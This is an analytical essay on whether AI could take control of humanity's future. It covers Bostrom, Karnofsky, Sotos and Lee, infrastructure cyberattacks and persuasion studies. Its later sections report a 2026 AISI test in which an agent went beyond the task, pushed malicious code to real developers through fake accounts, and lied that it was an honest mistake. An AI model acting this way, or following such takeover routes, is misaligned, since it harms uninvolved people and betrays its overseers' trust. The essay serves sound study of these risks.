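Economic history supports them too. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth became more than 140 times faster between the farming and industrial periods, although human brains changed little. Bostrom credits some of the acceleration to denser populations, in which ideas spread more easily and people could specialise. So he does not attribute human power to intelligence alone, though people who repeat his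 gorilla comparison often leave this out.

Intelligence still matters. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) notes that species that are good at learning alone also tend to be good at learning from others, perhaps because both depend on the same basic mental abilities. Chimpanzees raised among humans and given human tools still do not learn engineering. The second premise is therefore partly true. Humans needed intelligence to gain power over other animals, but they also needed many people, inherited knowledge, tools and a very long time.

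The claim can also become true by definition. Andrew (1999), reviewing a revised edition of Warwick's book in *In the Mind of the Machine*, complains that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with "the power to dominate". Under that definition, the most intelligent machine will dominate, but nobody can tell beforehand whether a machine that is good at mathematics and planning is intelligent in this sense. Carlsmith avoids the problem by leaving success at achieving objectives out of his definition.

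### Cats, emus and omnipotence

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski looked for cases in which intelligence fails. In a 2016 talk, published as *Superintelligence* on Idle Words, he imagined Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour for years and still be unable to make it go in if it did not want to. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI would start without a body and, like Hawking, would have to talk people into doing things. He then imagined Albert Einstein, who could pick the cat up but would probably get scratched.

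His third example is from 1932, when Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered whenever the soldiers fired, and the army gave up after killing only a small fraction of them.

The cat and emu cases are good examples of how intelligence can achieve little in a single encounter, but they are weaker evidence about the fate of a species. Most cats end up in the carrier when someone has gloves and a towel, and people decide where many cats live and whether they can breed. The emus won against a few soldiers, but farmers later had more success with bounties and fences. In both cases, people got their way once they had enough helpers, equipment and time. The examples therefore offer some comfort about resisting a superintelligence, but only while it lacks these things.

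Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom claimed far too much for intelligence. His review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), attributes to Bostrom the belief that an "almost omnipotent superintelligence" will appear fairly soon after AI reaches human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom had never said intelligence could be infinite or produce omnipotence.

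The institute is right that the argument does not require omnipotence, since humans have endangered gorillas without being omnipotent. But Davis also doubted that a superintelligence could easily outwit "the united efforts of eight billion people", and the institute's point does not answer that doubt. Gorillas have never organized against humans, whereas people can warn one another, pass laws and cut off electricity. A machine would therefore need a larger advantage over humanity than humans needed over gorillas, or would have to keep people from uniting against it.

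### Copies in place of a society

If humans do owe their power mainly to large societies, AI might gain the same kind of power by forming something like a society of its own. Its members would not need to grow up or go to school, because a copy of a model such as DeepSeek's R1 has everything the original learned in training. That training includes a large share of what humans have written down, so each copy starts with much of the culture that people took thousands of years to accumulate.

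In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how large such a society could be. He assumed that each system could do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely at a computer, and he deliberately left out superintelligence. AI usually takes far more computing power to train than to run, so he reasoned that a developer with enough computers to train a system could use them to run a great many copies of it.

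Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that such a system would arrive in about 2036 and take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetical operations to train. Running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The division is simple:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

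The computing power used to train one system would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel at the time. Karnofsky thought the copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, until they numbered in the billions. He argued that a population that large could threaten civilisation if it set out to, even if each copy had only ordinary human skills.

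Cotra's central estimate for running a system was about ten times higher than the one Karnofsky used, and using it would cut the total to about 30 million copies. The calculation also assumes that a developer who has paid for training can pay as much again to run the copies. Karnofsky thought investors would provide the money once the system had shown what it could do.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's computers could devote about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day to running models. At that rate, Karnofsky's 10<sup>30</sup> operations would take about 270 years. If one copy needs as much computing power as he assumed, OpenAI could have run about a million copies at once.

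Epoch AI, a research group, based its own estimate on the amount of text produced instead of on brains. It estimated that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives roughly 80 million digital workers. But on a set of software tasks, the GPT-5 model needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

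The figure of 7 million workers covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Epoch AI says they could not replace 7 million employees. But the number is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and its *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. If both trends continued and Anthropic kept spending the same share of its computing budget on running models, each year it could run about fifty times as many copies of an equally capable model as the year before. The number of copies of the best models would grow more slowly, because newer and better models cost more to run.

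Numbers alone do not make a society productive. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had people build paper planes over several generations, each learning from the last. The planes improved most in the smallest groups. A paper plane is simple, so the result may not carry over to science or industry, but it shows that adding people does not always help. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (2024) argues that how well people coordinate is an important link between clever individuals and a clever society.

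Epoch AI notes that millions of copies of one model could learn from their work at the same time and share the results, which would let them accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But Muthukrishna and Henrich's collective brain benefits from combining ideas that had been separate. Identical copies would begin with the same ideas and the same blind spots, so a million copies of one engineer might design bridges that all had the same fault.

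In his review, Andrew raised a different problem with any argument from numbers. He thought the fair comparison was between a breakaway group of machines and humans working with loyal machines, which made a takeover look less likely to him. Karnofsky answered that this depended on how many of the machines would stay loyal. If developers train their systems in similar ways, the systems might have similar goals and find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. Karnofsky thought this reasonably likely but did not claim to know.

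### Whether the goals would conflict

Karnofsky set aside the question of motive and asked only what AI systems could do if they turned against people. Many critics think AI systems would never do so. Cegłowski saw no reason why an intelligent machine should be more ambitious than the cleverest person he had known, a roommate who spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*. Kaplan says that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, and that a superintelligent one would wait for someone to give it a task.

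In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, by Ma (2026), Hinton says that AI agents mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, but may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. His worry does not require a machine to be ambitious or to develop desires spontaneously. Carlsmith argues more generally that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a machine that plans well will often have a reason to seek them. He contrasts such a machine with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

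Kaplan's best example is the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards and told the program to look for advanced ways to attack computer systems. After breaking in, the program finished the task and reported the results, which Kaplan takes as proof that it had no independent goals. But OpenAI had not asked it to break into another company. It did so to help it pass the test, which is a harmful subgoal of the kind Hinton describes. The episode counts against the idea that a machine would rebel, but gives some support to the idea that it could do damage while following instructions.

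A conflict of goals is therefore plausible, but its severity is uncertain. Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe into six steps, including that some AI systems would seek power in harmful ways and that this would grow until all of humanity had lost control. In 2021 he put the chance of all six coming true by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, but it shows that someone can take the argument very seriously and still expect no catastrophe.

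### The form that survives

The simple argument from animals to machines fails, because it credits intelligence with power that humans gained partly from numbers, culture and tools. A more modest version stands up better:

1. Humans became powerful because they could think, learn from one another and work together in large societies with good tools.
2. AI systems could come to think, learn and work together at least as well as humans do, and in very large numbers.
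3. They could also gain the use of enough tools and resources, whether people provide these or the systems acquire them.
4. If such systems pursued goals that conflict with people's goals, they could take control of humanity's future.

This version doesn't require an AI to be omnipotent or, as Karnofsky showed, superintelligent. It also explains why the change could come much faster than the rise of humans did. An AI would arrive in a world that already has the mines, forges and factories that Lee's traveller lacks, as well as banks, laboratories and delivery companies, though all of these would belong to other people.

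The third step is the hardest to establish. Sotos and Lee think getting such things would be slow and difficult, so Lee wants people to concentrate on guarding the physical world. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way. The comparison with gorillas cannot settle this disagreement, because humans never had to get their first tools from gorillas.

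## The argument that danger lies in physical reach

Sotos thinks superintelligence is a secondary concern at most, and that most people who fear it are worrying about the wrong thing. He argues that a machine can harm people only through its effectors, the means by which it acts on the world, so anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should spend their limited money and effort on guarding those, starting with biotechnology.

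### A mind with no way out

Sotos compares an isolated machine to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can barely move or speak. He says an intelligence that cannot communicate or move anything cannot affect human lives, "no matter how smart, how dull, how benevolent, or how evil" it is.

Something can do great harm without being intelligent. The asteroid, the smallpox virus and the Black Death had no minds. Snakes have tiny brains, but they bite about 5 million people a year and kill about 100,000. Joseph Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but he controlled the Soviet security services and used them to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, when the country was not at war. Sotos points out that Stalin could not have done this in Switzerland with the same brain.

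The Swiss example supports his argument less than it seems to. Lenin lived in Zurich until April 1917, and by November he was running the Russian government. His effectors at the start were modest: a small party, a gift for argument and Germany's permission to cross its territory by train. Stalin later won control of the Soviet state by outmanoeuvring his rivals. The security services did the killing, but he needed political skill to get command of them.

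Sotos argues mainly that, whatever the physical means of attack, people using savant software will pose much the same threat before a superintelligence does. In an example he takes from Bostrom's book, a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos accepts that this could happen but thinks worrying about it today is misguided, when malicious people could use narrower software and their own laboratories. He reasons that savant software for biology must come first, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with everything else.

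This reasoning has a gap, since one general system could become very good at biology and many other things at once. But Sotos's practical advice doesn't depend on which abilities come first, because safeguards that stop a malicious scientist from misusing a laboratory would also hinder a machine. He wants people to assume the worst about a new superintelligence's mind and limit what it could do, so that even one with Stalin's aims would have little more power to pursue them than Stalin would have had in Switzerland.

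### The vulnerability window

Sotos argues that even a superintelligence with a perfect plan may have to wait for its materials. This is his answer to people who think such defences are hopeless because a superintelligence would foresee and evade them all. He imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a plan that people could not resist. The plan might require seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, the DNA sequence of every human, or 5G transmitters every thousand feet around the world. None of these exists, and the machine could not produce them at once just by thinking. Sotos calls the wait a *vulnerability window*, because people could still stop the plan during that time.

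Lee's article in Understanding AI gives the example of Leo Szilard, a physicist who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful new kind of bomb. He could not build one by himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and the first bombs were not ready until 1945. By then their use was up to President Truman, and Szilard had no say. Lee thinks an AI with an idea for a superweapon would face the same problems of getting help and keeping control.

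Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, described a similar obstacle in a podcast interview that InternetUA summarised in November 2026. He said that even an AI that could design a structure to capture all of a star's energy would have to start with ordinary construction, and that building a bulldozer factory requires bulldozers.

The length of the window depends on the superintelligence's plan. It could choose one that needed little new equipment, and people might already have built some of that equipment for other purposes, such as phone transmitters and DNA databases. Sotos accepts that several dangerous effectors would be available from the first day, which is why he wants people to secure them now. People would also have to notice that the window had opened in order to use it.

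### Counting who could end civilisation

Sotos also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. He uses a formula from his earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), in which he asked how long a civilisation anywhere in the galaxy might keep the ability to send signals between the stars. When he applies the formula to superintelligence, he defines the end of civilisation as either human extinction or a collapse deep enough to destroy that kind of technical ability.

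Suppose that *N* people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year, whether through malice, madness or mistake. Civilisation survives a year only if none of them does it, which has a probability of (1 − *P*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The probability of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ny*</sup>. The median lifetime is the number of years at which this probability falls to one half:

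$$\text{median lifetime} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

When *P* is small, the median lifetime is roughly 0.69 divided by the product of *N* and *P*. Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The product is then 0.003, and the median lifetime is 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists, it is 23 years.

If a superintelligence becomes the 3,001st actor and is exactly as dangerous as one of the biologists, the median lifetime falls by 28 days. In the world with 30,000 biologists, it falls by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more to human survival than one extra molecular biologist.

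### A more dangerous machine

The loss is small because the machine in this example is no more dangerous than a person. Sotos says that a machine a hundred times as dangerous as a biologist would be equivalent to a hundred more biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". By his formula, such a machine would shorten the median lifetime by about seven and a half years.

He then imagines a "massively more murderous" machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which makes it as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. Adding this machine to the formula cuts the median lifetime of civilisation from 231 years to about 13.

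| Who could end civilisation | Median lifetime |
|---|---|
| 3,000 people | 231 years |
| 3,001 people | 231 years, less 28 days |
| 3,000 people and a machine as dangerous as 100 of them | 224 years |
| 3,000 people and a machine with a 5 per cent chance each year | 13 years |
| 180,000 people | 3.9 years |
| 180,000 people and a machine with a 5 per cent chance each year | 3.0 years |

*Each person has a one-in-a-million chance each year.*

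Sotos regards 5 per cent a year as a generous assumption. He bases it on the 2008 Oxford survey, whose participants gave a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people by 2100. Spread over 92 years, that is about 0.06 per cent a year. Even a machine with that yearly chance of ending civilisation would cut the median lifetime by 36 years. The participants' estimate also already allowed for the possibility that nobody would build a superintelligence.

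Another of Sotos's examples shows the same effect with a single reckless billionaire. If making a civilisation-ending plague cost a billion dollars, he calculates, 2,755 people and families could have afforded it in 2021. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median lifetime would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance each year, the median would fall to 4.2 years. The same arithmetic applies to a single reckless machine. In his earlier paper, Sotos notes that one capable actor who is certain to act reduces the median lifetime to zero.

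He argues in defence that the number of dangerous people will grow large before any murderous machine exists. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them could end civilisation, its median lifetime would be less than four years, and a murderous machine would shorten that by only about ten months.

But that number is very uncertain. Nobody has shown that a microbe able to end civilisation is possible, and Sotos argues only that nobody can rule it out. He says in his earlier paper that the number of people engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller than 180,000. If that many people had been able to end civilisation since August 2021, when his second paper came out, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have had about a 39 per cent chance of lasting until December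 2026. Its survival is mild evidence that the true risk is lower.

If hardly anyone can yet end civilisation, a machine that could would account for most of the danger. Sotos partly concedes this when he writes that a breakthrough in AI brings great risk "only if it precedes breakthroughs in biotechnology". So superintelligence is unimportant only if biotechnology becomes dangerous enough first.

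He also describes a ceiling effect. If people already had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. This is true, but his 3,000 biologists are far below that ceiling. At one-in-a-million odds each, they have about a 6 per cent chance of ending civilisation in 20 years, and the murderous machine would raise it to 66 per cent. To reach 99 per cent without the machine, each biologist would have to be about 77 times as dangerous as Sotos assumed.

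Sotos stresses that the loss from one more actor shrinks with the square of the number of people who can already end civilisation. That is partly a result of measuring danger in lost years. With ten times as many dangerous people, civilisation's expected lifetime is a tenth as long, and the extra actor removes a tenth as large a share of it. The extra actor's chance of ending civilisation in a given year is the same in both cases, so making that actor safe would remove just as much yearly risk in the more dangerous world, though it would gain fewer years.

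### Actors that influence one another

The formula also assumes that the actors are independent. This is doubtful even for people, who form groups, copy one another's crimes and report suspicious colleagues, and it is more doubtful for software. If a superintelligence with no wish to hurt anyone taught 50,000 people how to make a civilisation-ending plague, the formula would again give a median lifetime of about 13 years. A machine could also reduce the risk by helping people to detect outbreaks and make vaccines.

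Copies are even harder to count. If a million copies of a system each had the same one-in-a-million chance as a biologist and acted independently, the median lifetime would be about eight months. If the copies always made the same choice, they would count as a single actor and shorten the median lifetime by 28 days. The actual effect would probably lie between these extremes, because copies share training but meet different situations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that systems built on the same model can make the same errors at the same time, which could turn a local failure into a much wider one.

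The number of dangerous people could also grow, and Sotos's earlier paper includes a correction for this. If the number rose by 2 per cent a year, the 231 years would shrink to about 86. He thinks savant software will speed up this growth by making biological work easier, so his own argument is a reason to worry even about AI that is not superintelligent.

The formula is still useful for showing which assumptions matter. It shows that many slightly dangerous people can be as great a threat as one very dangerous machine, and that protecting an effector from all of them may be the best use of limited money. It cannot show that superintelligence is unimportant, because the result depends on how dangerous Sotos assumes the machine to be.

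### Singularism and physicalism

Lee turned the idea that reach matters most into a policy he calls *physicalism*. He thinks the best way to prevent an AI takeover is to keep humans firmly in control of the physical world. (The name is unrelated to the philosophical theory that everything is physical.) He calls the opposing view *singularism*, after the "singularity", a time of runaway technological change, and Bostrom's "singleton", a single AI or other entity that controls the world. Singularists believe that the first superintelligence could quickly become powerful enough to take over, so they care most about whether its goals agree with ours.

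*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a clear example of singularism. The institute's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Like singularists, Lee expects computers to match people at thinking and perhaps surpass them, and he finds it entirely plausible that millions of virtual programmers could speed up AI research. He disagrees with them about whether a superintelligence could then build a weapon and take over. He notes that Bostrom's book has less than three pages on how this might happen, and that its two scenarios rely on self-replicating technology and an engineered virus. Lee doubts that a disembodied AI could secretly develop machines that build things atom by atom. The nearest thing people have is the computer chip, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

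Bostrom had warned readers not to fixate on the details of his scenarios, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. This makes his claim very hard to test, because whenever someone shows that one plan would fail, he can suppose there is another. But Lee cannot rule out every plan by finding problems with two. Lee's examples give good reason to expect a takeover to be slow and difficult, and much weaker reason to think it impossible.

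Lee also doubts that an AI could gain power through persuasion. He thinks it might trick gullible people into sending money or revealing secrets, but that it would need co-conspirators who would work for months or years without telling their friends and families. He argues that people trust old friends more than strangers, and that an AI has no friends and cannot meet anyone in person.

The atomic bomb suggests that this requirement is too strict. Most of the people who worked on the bomb did not know what they were making. They needed wages and instructions, and some were patriotic, but they did not have to join a conspiracy. An AI with money and a plausible cover story might likewise hire people who would never knowingly help it. Lee's objection is more convincing when applied to the people in charge, who would have to either understand the whole project or fail to ask about it.

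It is also hard to say when a machine is safely cut off, because people may act on its words. Sotos counts words as an effector and observes that words from ordinary human brains have helped to start every war in history. Anyone who thinks the danger lies in physical reach therefore has to worry about what people do with a machine's advice, as well as which machinery it can operate.

The two views lead to different priorities. A singularist may think humanity will get only one chance to give a superintelligence the right goals. Lee expects billions of intelligent AIs with many different goals, including some that criminals, terrorists, foreign governments and bored teenagers will build to do harm. Better methods of giving an AI its maker's goals would not protect against these AIs. Lee thinks limiting the damage they can do would be easier than stopping people from building them, so he would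 guard infrastructure and weapons and be cautious about robots.

In 2023 Lee expected any takeover to take decades, which would give people plenty of time to change course. He has since gone further in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about when AI could sustain itself without people. He thought it might never happen, while she thought it was nearly imminent.

People can choose more than one kind of protection. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) object to arguments that AI safety must wait for more urgent problems, because work on safe machines may help with those problems too. Sotos could answer that money spent on one thing is not available for another. But he has no reliable figures for the danger from either people or machines, and his formula would need both to justify moving money away from superintelligence.

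### Gaining new effectors

The argument that danger lies in physical reach is most convincing if an AI's reach stays roughly as people left it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues explain why it might not in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They examine the common argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy it, and could stop the threat at any of them. People could decline to build the machine, refuse it resources, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave perhaps the shortest version, that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

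Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning, persuasion and technical work. It could make money by trading, impersonate people with fake video and audio, and break into military or industrial networks through undiscovered flaws. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. On this view, it would not need people to give it a weapon or a bank account.

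In Sotos's chart of threats to humanity, "new inventions" is the only threat that first appears with superintelligence. He thinks a superintelligence would not need to invent anything as long as people left existing weapons and laboratories poorly guarded. If people followed his advice and guarded them well, inventions would matter more, but his calculation does not include them.

Still, the routes that Swoboda and colleagues describe begin with some effector. A machine cannot trade without access to a market, or hack a network it cannot reach. Their reply shows how a machine with a little reach could gain much more, but it does not refute Sotos's claim about a completely isolated mind. It also relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A machine could be far better than any human hacker and still fail to get into a particular system, especially one with no outside connection.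 It might get money and passwords quickly, but a new factory would still take time to build.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but doubt people would use it well. Developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody fully understands how the models work. Companies would also have to cooperate while competing for profit. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, no leading laboratory joined. That is a poor sign for voluntary restraint, though companies might respond differently to a law or to clearer evidence of danger.

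People may also extend an AI's reach for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter about Tactus, a touch-sensing textile developed by researchers at Meta. He joked in the headline that Meta was building the hands a superintelligence needs to take over the world. Lee had earlier warned, more seriously, that robots could become useful to an AI as they improved, though in 2023 they were too few and too clumsy to help one much.

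### Intelligence is not enough, and a body is not necessary

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, argue that superhuman thinking does not by itself make a system an existential danger, because the system's effects depend on what it can use and what people allow it to do. But they reject the objection that AI is harmless because it has no body, since AI can act through software, organisations and people.

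They describe five properties that help to determine what an AI could do on its own:

- capability, meaning how well it performs the relevant tasks
- autonomy, meaning how far it can choose and carry out actions without human approval
- access to tools, networks or people through which it can act
- persistence, meaning how long its activity continues
- strategic competence, meaning how well it responds when others try to stop it.

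A system can be dangerous without having all of these. One with little autonomy could help a malicious person, and a single action could do lasting damage without any long-term plan.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish what a system is permitted to do from what it can do. A company might authorise a system only to recommend payments but accidentally give it a password that lets it make them. Or the system might have no such password but persuade an employee to pay. The restriction would not prevent the payment in either case. Anyone who wants to limit a system's reach therefore has to find out what it can cause, including through people.

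Sienicki and Sienicki treat a catastrophe and a permanent loss as separate steps, each of which needs its own explanation. Survivors of a terrible plague might rebuild, and people could lose control of their future for good by gradually giving it up, without any plague. Sotos's formula, by contrast, stops at the first civilisation-ending event and ignores any recovery.

Their framework is more useful for identifying what to investigate than for measuring it. They write a system's effective power as a function of its capabilities, autonomy, resources, authority and coordination with others, but they do not specify how much each factor counts. The framework therefore cannot be used to determine whether a very intelligent system with few ways to affect the world is more dangerous than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. It also cannot be used to estimate how quickly the intelligent system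 could gain more ways to affect the world, which is what Lee and the singularists most need to know.

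## How software without a body affects the physical world

Software can act on the physical world through the equipment it is connected to, the people it persuades or pays, and the robots it controls. An online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, compares an AI on its owner's servers to a crime boss who runs an empire from behind bars. The comparison is only partly apt, because the crime boss had an organisation before he was jailed, while an AI would have to find its helpers and machinery from its owner's servers.

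### Attacks on machinery

An attack over a network needs a way in, equipment controlled by software, and enough knowledge of that equipment to send it harmful commands. Lee's article in Understanding AI gives three examples, which a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center picked as the most important of the previous 15 years.

The earliest case was Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer) that researchers discovered in 2010. Somebody, probably the American or Israeli government, had aimed it at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months and continued enriching uranium.

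The plant's control computers had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the worm in on a USB stick, and after that it needed no instructions. It was about half a megabyte, smaller than many photographs, and had no general intelligence. People had done the thinking beforehand by finding out exactly which equipment the plant used.

In December 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia took over computers that controlled part of the Ukrainian power grid and cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers. They had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks preparing the attack. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand.

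In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. They did not take over the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, partly for fear that the infection would spread. It stayed shut for about five days, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. The criminals did not need to know how a pipeline works to cause this, because the company stopped the flow of fuel in response to the attack.

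Lee found this record reassuring. He wrote that if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would still be a nuisance rather than an existential threat. Three attacks in 15 years would become one every two and a half weeks, and an attack like the one in Ukraine would black out 2 million people. Lee is right that humanity would survive that, but "nuisance" is too mild a word. Recovery could also take longer in a country whose engineers can no longer work the switches by hand.

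AI models can now carry out long attacks in simulations. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had two simulated networks for testing this ability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both that month. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the easier network and 3 of 10 on the harder one. According to gentic.news, the easier network represents a 32-step break-in at a company, which would take human experts about 20 hours, and the harder one represents an industrial control system. At a real plant, unlike in a simulation, any of the seven failed attempts on the control system might alert the staff.

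### The July 2026 test

Two months later, AI agents in another AISI test targeted real people without being told to. AISI had asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the researchers deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. They did not tell the agents to avoid people and systems outside the simulation. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data.

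In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the problem within the rules and failed. It then chose an open-source project that it believed the simulated network relied on. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to them and made fake accounts, which it used to press the maintainer to accept the code.

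A suspicious member of the public opened the code in a secure environment and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. Mythos 5 claimed the problem was an honest mistake and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It stopped only when it used up its text allowance for the run.

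The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th. They ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. It also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents had used the accounts it left behind. This was a very small example of the cooperation between copies that Karnofsky worried about.

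The faulty instructions only partly explain this behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Mythos 5 may also have thought the developers were part of the simulation. AISI investigated this by rebuilding the test with simulated people and running it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

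Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays. When researchers inserted remarks about the risk to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, the model gave it up unprompted only 2 per cent of the time. Adding information that the developers were real and that the approach was wrong raised this only to 5 per cent. Warnings were therefore far more effective before an attack than during one, so anyone who discovers such an attack in progress would do better to cut the connection than to reason with the model.

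Three newer Anthropic models started the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped produce this improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. If they did, the low figures are weak evidence of how those models would behave with real targets.

Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", as quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The company said it had not seen a similar attempt to manipulate real people before, and that the protections in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer was. UK AISI accepts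 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Mythos 5 failed to get its code accepted, but other agents have broken into real systems. OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had been left connected by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. Most of those records showed no sign of an internet connection that Claude could have misused, so the failure rate is not four in 481 million. Nobody has reported physical damage from any of these break-ins.

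### Persuasion

A program that persuades someone can act through that person, using their vote, their keys or their access to the power station where they work. Researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds, usually by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation with the model.

In the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model did. When the researchers combined every method that made a model more persuasive, the model shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after a conversation, 36 to 42 per cent of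 the effect remained.

Filling arguments with facts and figures worked best, although the most persuasive versions of the models also got more of these facts wrong. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

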